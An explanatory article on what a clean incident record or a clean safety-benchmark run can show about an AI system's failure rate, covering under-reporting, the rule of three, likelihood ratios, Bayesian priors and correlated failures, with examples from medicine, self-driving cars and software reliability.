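# What a Record Without Incidents Shows When Use, Detection and Reporting Differ

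## How a failure becomes a recorded incident

An AI incident is an event in which the failure or misuse of an AI system harmed someone, or breached someone's systems or rights. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a cyclist and a chatbot encouraging a user to hurt himself. Public databases collect incidents, mostly from the news, and a few governments now require certain companies to report them. A buyer who finds no incidents under a vendor's name takes some reassurance from that, and a minister may do the same when a country has no recorded incidents. How much reassurance this justifies depends on how incidents get into the record.

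Two imaginary AI assistants have no recorded incidents. The office assistant drafts letters for a handful of law firms and ran 1,000 sessions last year. The phone assistant answers billing questions in a telephone company's app and ran a million sessions. Which is safer?

The phone assistant has had a thousand times as many chances to go wrong, and that counts in its favour, but only if somebody would have noticed the trouble and passed it on. A lawyer whose client suffers from a botched letter will ring the vendor within the day. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a bill may just pay it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name three things that any raw count of incidents mixes together: how readily people observe and report them, how widely people use the system, and how often it does harm for a given amount of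 use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list the same three. (The papers share three authors, so this is closer to one opinion than two.)

### From use to entry

A system that is not used has no incidents to record. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, counted in miles, hours, sessions, runs or users. A million billing questions contain almost no exposure to medical errors, so the phone assistant's clean record in answering them is no evidence about how it would handle a question on insulin.

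Next the system has to fail, and the failure has to hurt someone. A failure that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. The failure rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, so it covers both steps. A careful lawyer who catches bad clauses before they go out therefore lowers the office assistant's failure rate, even though the software is no better. The same software has a higher failure rate at a firm where nobody checks.

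*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble build up slowly and rarely produce "a discrete reportable event". A product that mainly causes harms like these could go years without a recorded incident.

Once an incident has happened, someone has to notice it and trace the harm back to the AI system. The detection probability is the chance that this happens. An applicant who loses a flat because a model scored her badly knows that she lost the flat, but she may never learn about the model. Noticing also takes time. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission's reporting framework has separate entries for the date an incident began and the date it was detected. Between those dates, the incident is missing from the record.

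The reporting probability is the chance that an incident, once noticed, reaches the record a person is reading. Members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to file a useful report. Companies have the knowledge and often the data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the comprehensive logs that developers and deployers can collect on their own systems with public databases, which hold only what someone published or volunteered. A vendor can therefore have many incidents in its internal files and none in its public record.

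An incident can still be lost at the last stage, publication. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU's AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to pool them or share them with the public. Databases that depend on the news include only incidents that journalists choose to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that matches AI incidents to companies' risk disclosures, warns that such databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. News coverage can also come late. The average delay was 170 days in the autonomous-vehicle entries that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media-reported cases.

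The recording probability is the detection probability multiplied by the reporting probability. If users notice half of the phone assistant's incidents and one in ten of those reaches the database, the recording probability is 0.05.

Epidemiologists split the problem in the same place. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* separates infections in people who never see a doctor from infections that a doctor sees but the surveillance system misses. In *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023) estimated each step from infection to report during the first wave of the pandemic. About 83% of infected people had symptoms. Of those, 43% met the criteria for a test, 37% of that group sought care, and 70% of those who sought care got tested. The test detected 79% of true cases, and 80% of positive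 results reached the public health office.

None of those figures looks very low on its own, but multiplied together they imply that only about 6% of infections were reported. The team's simulation estimated 18 infections for every reported case, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 12 to 29. The least reliable figure is the 70%. The team's own survey suggested that only about a fifth of people who sought care got a test, but they judged that too low and used a figure from an influenza pandemic instead. Because the steps multiply, using the survey figure would have more than tripled the estimated number of infections per reported case.

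### The expected number of entries

The same multiplication gives the number of incidents a record should contain on average:

expected recorded incidents = failure rate × exposure × recording probability

(Exposure times recording probability is the effective exposure, the amount of use that a zero actually covers.)

The actual number will vary around that average, and this variation is usually modeled with a Poisson distribution. The model suits events that are rare on any one occasion, have many occasions to happen, and do not trigger each other. If the expected count is μ, the chance of seeing none is e to the power minus μ, where e is about 2.718. For example, suppose each of a million sessions has a 5-in-a-million chance of producing a recorded incident, so the expected count is 5. The chance that one session produces none is 0.999995. The chance that all of them produce none is 0.999995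 to the power of a million, or about 0.0067, which is e to the minus 5.

Deaths by horse kick in the Prussian army are the textbook case. Over 20 years, 14 army corps lost 196 men this way, or 0.7 per corps per year. The Poisson model predicts about 139 corps-years without a death, and there were 144. AI incident records can follow the same pattern. Abraham and colleagues count 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. At that average, the model predicts that 56% of months will have no incidents, and 57% had none. Some of that agreement is luck, since the cars' mileage changed a good deal over the decade. Still, more than half the months had no recorded incidents, even though incidents continued throughout the period.

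*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard argument for multiplying the rate of events by the probability that an event is recorded. If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, and each event is independently recorded with a fixed probability, the number of recorded events also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average equal to the original average times that probability.

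Suppose now that an unsafe assistant causes one incident in every 10,000 sessions.

| Assistant | Sessions | Recording probability | Expected recorded incidents if unsafe | Chance of a clean record if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Office | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Phone | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Phone | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

With 5 expected entries, an unsafe phone assistant would be very unlikely to have a clean record. With 0.1 expected, a clean record is very likely whether or not the assistant is safe. At 3 expected entries, the chance of a clean record is 5%, which is the basis of a shortcut called the rule of three. The table's last row has a thousand times the use of the first, but each failure is a thousand times less likely to be recorded. The expected count is therefore the same, and the extra use doesn't make a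 clean record stronger evidence of safety.

The count alone cannot separate a low failure rate from poor recording, because it depends only on the product of the failure rate and the recording rate. Brennan and colleagues remark that one can always explain the data by assuming that every event was reported. Adding variables does not reliably solve the problem. In their simulations, with 50 data points and a variable known to influence reporting, the method could not tell whether reporting rose or fell with that variable. Separating the two rates requires information from outside the data. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, corrected Brazil's tuberculosis figures by starting from a prior belief about the average reporting rate. They could do this because the World Health Organization had used separate studies to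 estimate the share of cases detected, which was between 84% and 91% in 2012 to 2014.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

This problem arose in medicine well before it arose in AI. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors not to treat a trial that finds no difference between treatments as proof that there is none. They cite a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for if it existed, but the researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Altman and Bland advise readers who are told there is no evidence of something to ask first whether there is any information at all. Bland calculates in *Detecting a single event*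 that it takes 229 observations to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-100 event.

The slogan in the paper's title is a warning, but it is false as a general rule, as the likelihood ratio shows. This ratio is the probability of the record if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. If the ratio is 1, the record does not help distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the record supports the conclusion that the system is safe.

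Suppose a safe assistant causes one incident per million sessions and an unsafe one causes one per 10,000. The office assistant's incidents are always recorded, and its probability of a clean record is 0.905 if it is unsafe and 0.999 if it is safe, a ratio of 0.91. The phone assistant's incidents are recorded with probability 0.05, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.0067 and 0.951, a ratio of 0.007.

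Turning that ratio into a belief requires a prior, the probability someone gives to "unsafe" before looking at the record. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds. Someone with a prior of 50% ends up at 48% for the office assistant and 0.7% for the phone assistant.

A clean record is evidence of safety exactly when an unsafe system would have left more recorded incidents, on average, than a safe one. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) reaches the same condition in general form and illustrates it with bear tracks. If bears leave tracks in snow, then looking around a cabin and finding none is evidence that no bear came. If nobody looked, the lack of reported tracks is not evidence of anything, and Stephens says the same of a drug whose side effects nobody has studied. He also describes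 a case in which a friend staying at the cabin covers up bear tracks, so there will be none whether or not a bear came.

An AI developer's clean record can be mild evidence of carelessness if careless developers record a much smaller share of their incidents. Suppose a careless developer has one incident per 10,000 sessions and records one in a thousand of those incidents, while a careful developer has one per million sessions and records half. Over a million sessions, the careless developer expects 0.1 recorded incidents and the careful one 0.5. The careless developer is then about 1.5 times as likely to have a clean record.

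Philosophers disagree about what remains of the slogan after this. Elliott Sober holds that it is literally false, because if finding something would support a hypothesis, then by the rules of probability, searching and failing to find it must count against the hypothesis to some degree. He reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that such evidence is usually very weak. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the mathematics but offers a different reading, which concerns who gets to say how strong the evidence is.

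His example is an expedition looking for a fossil halfway between two living species, to test whether they share an ancestor. To find one, the creature must have existed, a specimen must have fossilised, and the expedition must dig in the right spot. If the fossil turns up, the chances of fossilisation and discovery appear in both halves of the likelihood ratio and cancel, so scientists who disagree about those chances can still agree on the result. If nothing turns up, the chances don't cancel. One scientist concludes that the creature never lived and another that nobody has dug enough, and they cannot tell from the failed search which of them is right.

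Incident records have the same asymmetry. If the office assistant has one recorded incident, the likelihood ratio is about 91 with perfect recording and about 100 with a recording probability of 0.05, so the recording probability hardly matters. For the phone assistant's clean record, the ratio is 0.007 if the database catches one incident in 20 and 0.91 if it catches one in a thousand, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the recording probability.

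Strict statisticians would conclude that a fruitless search never counts as scientific evidence, though Strevens suspects that this may "go a little too far". For incident records it does, because people who cannot agree on a recording probability can often agree on a range. Suppose two analysts agree only that the phone assistant's recording probability is between 1% and 10%. If the assistant were unsafe, its record would have between 1 and 10 expected entries, and the chance of a clean record would be between 37% and one in 22,000. The analysts will disagree about how far to lower the odds that it is unsafe, but even one who assumes 1% should cut them by more than half. The office assistant's clean record is weak evidence whatever its recording probability, because even with perfect recording an unsafe office assistant would have only 0.1 expected entries.

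## What zero incidents says about the failure rate

The likelihood ratio compares two failure rates chosen in advance, one for a safe system and one for an unsafe system. A buyer with a clean record seldom has two such rates and would rather know how bad the system could be. The usual answer is an upper bound, the highest failure rate that still fits the record at a stated confidence. To start with the simplest case, suppose the buyer knows the exposure exactly and the record includes every incident.

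### The rule of three

Take a system that has run n sessions without an incident. Suppose that each session has the same probability p of causing one, and that no session affects another. (Real failures often come in clusters, and vendors change their systems, so both assumptions are generous.) The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

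(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a quick answer, take the natural logarithm of both sides. That gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n after n trials without a failure. This is slightly too high, but the error shrinks as n grows. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a test of an evaluator on 20 components that should have produced no signal. None did, so the exact upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. With 1,000 clean trials, the two figures are 0.299% and 0.300%.

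According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assuring AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Miles and hours don't come as separate trials, so the Poisson model suits them better. At a failure rate of λ per mile, the chance of N miles without a failure is e^(−λN). Setting that to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of λ = 2.996/N, or about 3/N again. The 3 becomes 0.7 at 50% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

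If every incident is recorded, the office assistant's 1,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of 3 incidents per 1,000 sessions, and the phone assistant's million clean sessions give an upper bound of 3 per million. The unsafe rate of one incident per 10,000 sessions lies between these bounds.

Doctors popularised the rule. T. A. Louis published the mathematics in a short note in 1981, and two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to physicians in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal crash. The lesson took time to spread. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) reminded surgeons of it when they were reporting zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. *Safety evaluation and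 confidence intervals* (1997) reports that studies without adverse events commonly omit the interval.

### How people misread the bound

The crudest mistake is to take zero incidents for a failure rate of zero, and it can slip into calculations unnoticed. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes an experimental blood test for a metabolic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The test had given some 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms when Smith's daughter, Casey, became the first baby to test positive. If the false-alarm rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder, but if it was 1 in 13,000, her chance of having it was only 4.9%.

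The opposite mistake is to treat the bound as an estimate. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example, the standard dye given to patients before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has one. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new dye at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate, but this doesn't mean the new dye is probably twelve times worse. If the two dyes were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new dye is no worse than the old.

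Using the high figure is not always cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with Casey's test. The rule of three allows a false-alarm rate of 3 in 13,000, which gives a chance of disease just under 2%, lower than any of the more plausible rates would give. A doctor who uses that rate to be careful about the test will therefore worry too little about the child.

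The 95% describes the method. Whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below a particular bound. If 1,000 AI products each cause an incident in one session out of 100 on average, and each has 500 sessions on record, about seven will have clean records by luck. The rule of three gives each of those seven a bound of 0.6%, which is below the true rate of 1%. Across all 1,000 products, the method still gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time, since the other 993 get higher bounds. But a buyer who considers only the products with clean records sees only bounds that are too low.

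Bounds are also a poor way to rank systems. The office assistant's bound is a thousand times the phone assistant's because the phone assistant has had a thousand times the use, so the bounds don't show which of the two fails more often per session.

The 3/n formula applies only if nobody adjusted the system to get zero failures. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for software that estimates the ages of shoppers buying restricted goods. It uses the formula to choose the number of under-18s in the test, such as 60 for a 5% failure rate and 600 for 0.5%. The software's age threshold is then set just above the highest estimate it gave to any of those under-18s, so it is certain to pass. The paper acknowledges that choosing the threshold afterwards could make the result too optimistic, and it treats the formula as a rule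 of thumb. The same problem arises when a vendor tunes a filter until it has no failures on the test set, then quotes 3/n without that caveat.

### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of the formula concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

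This is still the standard first calculation, though fleets have since driven much further. It is also the most favourable case for the cars, because it assumes no deaths. After a single death, the total needed rises to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as deadly as a human driver has a 95% chance of being involved in a death within 275 million miles, and so of failing the test. A car twice as safe still fails 78% of the time, and one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time.

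Estimating the failure rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The safer the cars are, the more driving this takes. More common events, such as injuries, take less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the cars' rate is no higher.

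The required distance also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock point out that the car industry sometimes settles for 50% confidence when it tests components. At 50%, the distance falls from 275 million miles to 64 million.

### Clean benchmarks

AI developers publish safety tests before they have any deployment record, and the same formula applies to a test with no harmful responses. AdvBench, a public set of requests for harmful content, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. That bound is useful for a harm that one user in a hundred might bring about, but almost useless for a harm that matters even at one in a million.

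Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the same point as a likelihood ratio. If a developer claims to have halved the rate of some harm from 1% to 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts, with no instance of the harm, is about 14 times likelier at the lower rate, which is decent support for the claim. If the claimed drop is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times likelier at the lower rate, enough to raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 56%. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot double the odds that the rate was halved if the original rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000.

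Kaur defends benchmarks here as much as Kaur criticises them. When the harm is common enough, at 1% for example, a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with a single harmful response. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful responses, so even the run with one favours the lower rate. But below a rate of about 0.13%, one harmful response is stronger evidence against the developer's claim than a clean run is for it.

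The way out for rare harms is a better attack, since more prompts of the same kind add so little. Suppose a team of attackers can get a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and from only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team makes "safe" nine times as probable relative to "unsafe". To get as much from random prompts that elicit harm in 0.1% of cases from an unsafe model and 0.05% from a safe one, a tester would need about 4,400 of them. (Those percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Nobody has measured them for a real team.)

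### Adding a prior

A Bayesian analysis includes what the buyer knew beforehand, which the upper bound leaves out. She starts with a prior over every possible failure rate, rather than just the safe and unsafe rates in the earlier example. She multiplies the prior weight of each rate λ by e^(−λN), the probability that a system with that rate would have a clean record after N hours, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The multiplication removes nearly all the weight from high rates but very little from very low ones.

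Suppose an analyst claims to know nothing about the failure rate and gives every rate the same weight. After N hours without an incident, 95% of her posterior lies below 2.996/N, which is about the 3/N bound from the rule of three. If she accepts this flat prior, she can say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below that bound.

The flat prior is one way to express ignorance. Harold Jeffreys, a British statistician and geophysicist, devised another that gives the same results whether one describes a system by its failure rate or by its average time between failures. For a Poisson rate, the Jeffreys prior weights each rate in proportion to 1/√λ, which favours low rates. Its 95% bound after a clean record is 1.92/N, more than a third lower than the flat prior's.

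| Prior | 95% bound after N clean hours | Average failure rate after N clean hours | Chance of another N clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.0/N | 1/N | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9/N | 0.5/N | 71% |

The choice of prior would matter little if the record held a few dozen incidents, because the data would outweigh it, but it can matter a lot when there are none. Winkler and colleagues applied a family of supposedly neutral priors to 10 trials without a failure and got bounds on the failure rate from practically zero to 23.8%. They argue that nobody can call the result objective when reasonable ways to represent ignorance disagree that much.

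Under the flat prior, the probability that the next trial succeeds after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of failure is 1/(n + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this result, called the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century. For the office assistant, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,002, about a third of its upper bound. With no trials at all, the rule gives an even chance of failure, which few people would believe of a new drug or a new office assistant. This is the core of the complaint by Winkler and colleagues. A prior that is symmetric around one half puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which is absurd in most real cases.

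Winkler and colleagues recommend using what people already know. A radiologist might expect the new dye to carry about the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, and be 95% sure that the risk is no more than five times that. They fit a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, to these beliefs. The fitted prior is equivalent to a study of 28 patients with 0.042 reactions. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average estimate drops to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%, against 1.8% from the rule of three. For Casey's test, they combined the 13,000 clean results with experts' opinions of the test and estimated a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, which put her chance of having the disorder at about 5%.

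The obvious objection is that the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and Winkler and colleagues' own example supports it. A beta curve fitted to the radiologist's two modest statements gives even odds that the new dye's risk is below about one in 700 million. The radiologist never said that. The choice of curve implies it, and this is why a trial of only 167 patients could cut the estimate by a factor of seven. If she had the same average expectation of 0.15% but held it as firmly as if she had already seen 5,000 patients, the same 167 patients without an incident would lower her estimate only to 0.145%. Winkler and colleagues would reply that it is better to state these judgments openly than to hide them in a rule of thumb. That is fair, but it does not help a buyer who has to choose between two vendors' priors.

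### Even odds of lasting as long again

Engineers of flight software faced this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far failure-free testing could go toward showing that a program met such a requirement.

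They started from the flat prior and calculated the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t. For a known failure rate λ, that chance is e^(−λt). Averaging it over the posterior gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program with 1,000 clean hours has even odds of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it would need a record of a billion clean hours.

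The exact odds depend on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, the same program would have a 71% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 50% chance of running another 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this kind of objection and answered that a different prior cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA used a different calculation, without a prior. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than 10 copies.

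The amount of use is not the obstacle for consumer AI that it was for flight software. An assistant with 100 million users who each spend an hour a day on it would reach 10 billion hours in 100 days. However, those hours can be counted together only if the users are all running the same system in comparable ways.

Littlewood and Strigini supposed that a program must have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and looked for priors strong enough to meet that requirement after only 1,000 hours of testing without failure. Such priors exist, but in one of their examples the tester must believe before any testing that the program has a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and in another, a 49.9% chance. The 1,000 hours of testing raised the first tester's estimate by about four percentage points and the second's by almost nothing.

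### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula needs a prior that covers every possible failure rate, and assessors seldom know enough to specify one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that convenient priors such as the beta distribution are defensible when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but questionable when there are none. The conservative method instead asks the assessor for only one or two beliefs she can justify. It then uses the prior that makes the system look worst among all those consistent with her beliefs. If the system passes under that prior, it passes under all the others.

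*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) works through the RAND problem from the position of a safety assessor. Based on simulation and checks on the car's backup safety systems, she starts out 90% confident that the death rate is at or below 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. She has no view about the remaining 10%. She wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

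Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The one least favourable to the cars puts 90% of its probability at the target rate and 10% just above the human rate. The 90% must lie at or below the target, and in that range a clean record is least probable at the target itself, so each clean mile counts least in the cars' favour if all 90% is there. The other 10% could lie anywhere above the target, but any of it between the target and the human rate would count as safe enough. Among rates worse than the human one, a clean record is most probable just above the human rate, so clean driving reduces the 10% most slowly there.

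The rest is an ordinary Bayesian update with two hypotheses. The prior odds are 9 to 1 that the cars meet the target, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts only 10% confident that the cars meet the target needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues report the 69 million and 476 million figures, and the same formula gives the others in the table.

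| Confidence beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed to be 95% sure that they are as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The even-odds row nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's figure, so on this question their figure is about what a cautious person would require if she gave even odds that the target is met. The last row shows the objection to informative priors most clearly, because an assessor who starts out 95% confident meets the standard without any driving. The advantage of a prior over a fitted curve is that everyone can see the belief responsible for the result and argue about it.

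The method is strict in other ways. No amount of driving without deaths will support a claim better than the target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one. Strong prior confidence also works against the claim if people die. To support a claim 20% better than the human rate after 43 deaths, the RAND approach needs about 5 billion miles and the conservative one needs 79 billion. The assessor had also set a floor of one death per million billion miles, the lowest rate she thought any car could achieve. After the deaths, the worst prior puts the optimistic 90% of her belief at that floor, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible.

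The most pessimistic prior for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that if an assessor chooses the prior that is most pessimistic about whether the failure rate is below some limit, then uses it to calculate the average rate, the result can be too optimistic. Calculating Casey's chance of disease from the rule-of-three bound would be the same kind of mistake.

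Unlike a car, a program can be completely free of faults, so an assessor can also have partial confidence that it is. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that the program is fault-free and assumes nothing about how often it fails otherwise. In the worst case, a faulty program fails rarely enough to have passed the tests but often enough to matter later. After any long run without failure, the chance of a second failure-free run of the same length is then at least 83%, compared with 50% under the flat prior. With 90% confidence that the program is fault-free, the chance is at least 97%, and with 10% it is at least 48%. If she can't assign any probability to the program being fault-free, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero, so the flat prior that Littlewood and Strigini used for ignorance was rather optimistic. A single observed failure also reduces the minimum to zero, because it shows that the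 program has a fault, and she assumed nothing about how often a faulty program fails.

These figures follow from a formula in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). Earlier solutions each covered a special case, but this formula allows any number of beliefs. Assessors can divide the possible failure probabilities into as many ranges as they want and assign a probability to each. As the ranges get narrower, the answer approaches the one a full prior would give.

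Salako and Muhammad's main example shows how many more failure-free demands are needed when the ranges are left wide. The software is a safety system that acts only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, and the claim is that it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. Supporting that claim under a uniform prior takes 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that gives those ranges the same probabilities needs 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, which the assessor may never have meant to assert.

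Salako and Muhammad concede that for very demanding requirements the partial beliefs still strongly influence the result, and that it is still unclear when anyone can justify them. One possible justification is the track record of a development method. If every earlier system built with that method met its target, Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next one will. The method needs eight successes out of eight to reach the 90% that cut the RAND mileage to 69 million. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that many software methods could show such a record, and someone would first have to establish that each of the eight systems had met its target.

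## Linked failures, changed systems and selected records

The rule of three puts the upper bound on a failure rate at 3 per million after a million clean runs. It assumes that each run was a separate test, that the system and its surroundings stayed the same throughout, and that nobody chose the record because it was clean. AI records often break all three assumptions, which can loosen the bound or make it worthless.

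### Runs that fail together

Every user of an AI model gets the same weights and often the same hidden instructions from the vendor. A trick for bypassing the safeguards may therefore work in thousands of sessions on the day somebody posts it, after months in which nobody knew about it. Failures can also spread between companies, as when a fault at one testing vendor affected four AI developers.

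*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models linked runs with two unknowns: the probability that any given run fails, and the probability that a run fails when the one before it failed. If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If the second is 99%, failures come in bursts of 100 on average, so there are a hundredth as many bursts as failures. A clean record shows only that no burst has begun, so a million clean runs count for as much as 10,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 per million to 300 per million. If the runs either all fail or all succeed, a million clean runs give as much information as one.

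Mild linkage does little harm by the same arithmetic, since failures that come in pairs only double the bound. The trouble is that assessors seldom know how strong the linkage is. Salako and Zhao therefore work out what an assessor can conclude if she merely suspects it, using the conservative method that picks the worst prior consistent with her beliefs. In their first example she is 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and she wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. Suppose she also allows a 5% chance that failures are linked. The worst-case priors then guarantee her this much confidence:

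| Clean runs | If she is sure the runs are independent | If she allows a 5% chance of linkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

The right-hand column falls because, as the clean record grows, a good program eventually becomes a poor explanation for it. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 5% chance of handling 300,000 of them without failure. A worse program whose runs all succeed or fail together has almost the same chance of a clean record after 300,000 runs as after one. Salako and Zhao give everyday examples of how this could happen. The test cases may all have been easy, or the checking procedure may be unable to recognise a failure. Either fault would produce a clean record of any length.

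The fall in guaranteed confidence comes partly from the method's caution. The assessor said "at most once in 100,000", and the worst prior puts her whole 75% at exactly that rate. If her 75% is instead confidence that the program has no faults, her guaranteed confidence never falls, but it levels off at about 94%. That ceiling is the more robust result, because more testing of the same kind cannot remove a doubt about the testing. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean runs support a 99% bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 runs if the runs are independent, but even a 0.35% prior chance that they are linked raises the bound to one failure in ten.

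A few early failures can help here. If the runs were perfectly linked, a single failure would mean that all of them failed, so a failure followed by a success rules that possibility out. A recorded failure also shows that the checks can catch something. After enough further successes, the assessor's guaranteed confidence approaches certainty, which it could not do with a clean record. However, each failure greatly increases the number of successes she needs, and failures in a row increase it further. If she initially thought linkage at least as probable as a reliable program, a few isolated failures leave her guaranteed confidence at zero, no matter how long the program then runs without failing.

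### One version in one setting

Engineers who want to reuse an existing product in a new safety role sometimes offer its service history as evidence, an approach they call "proven in use". Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, examine when the mathematics supports such an argument. Software faults are present from the beginning and cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. If there are many faults, each rarely triggered, and the inputs arrive at random, the failures follow a Poisson process, provided that the pattern of inputs doesn't change. Schäbe and Braband derive three requirements from this. First, the old and new environments must be similar, and so must the products, which means that a product with a bug fixed usually counts as a different one. Second, every failure must be observable and recorded. Third, all time in use must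 be recorded, including when a unit goes out of service.
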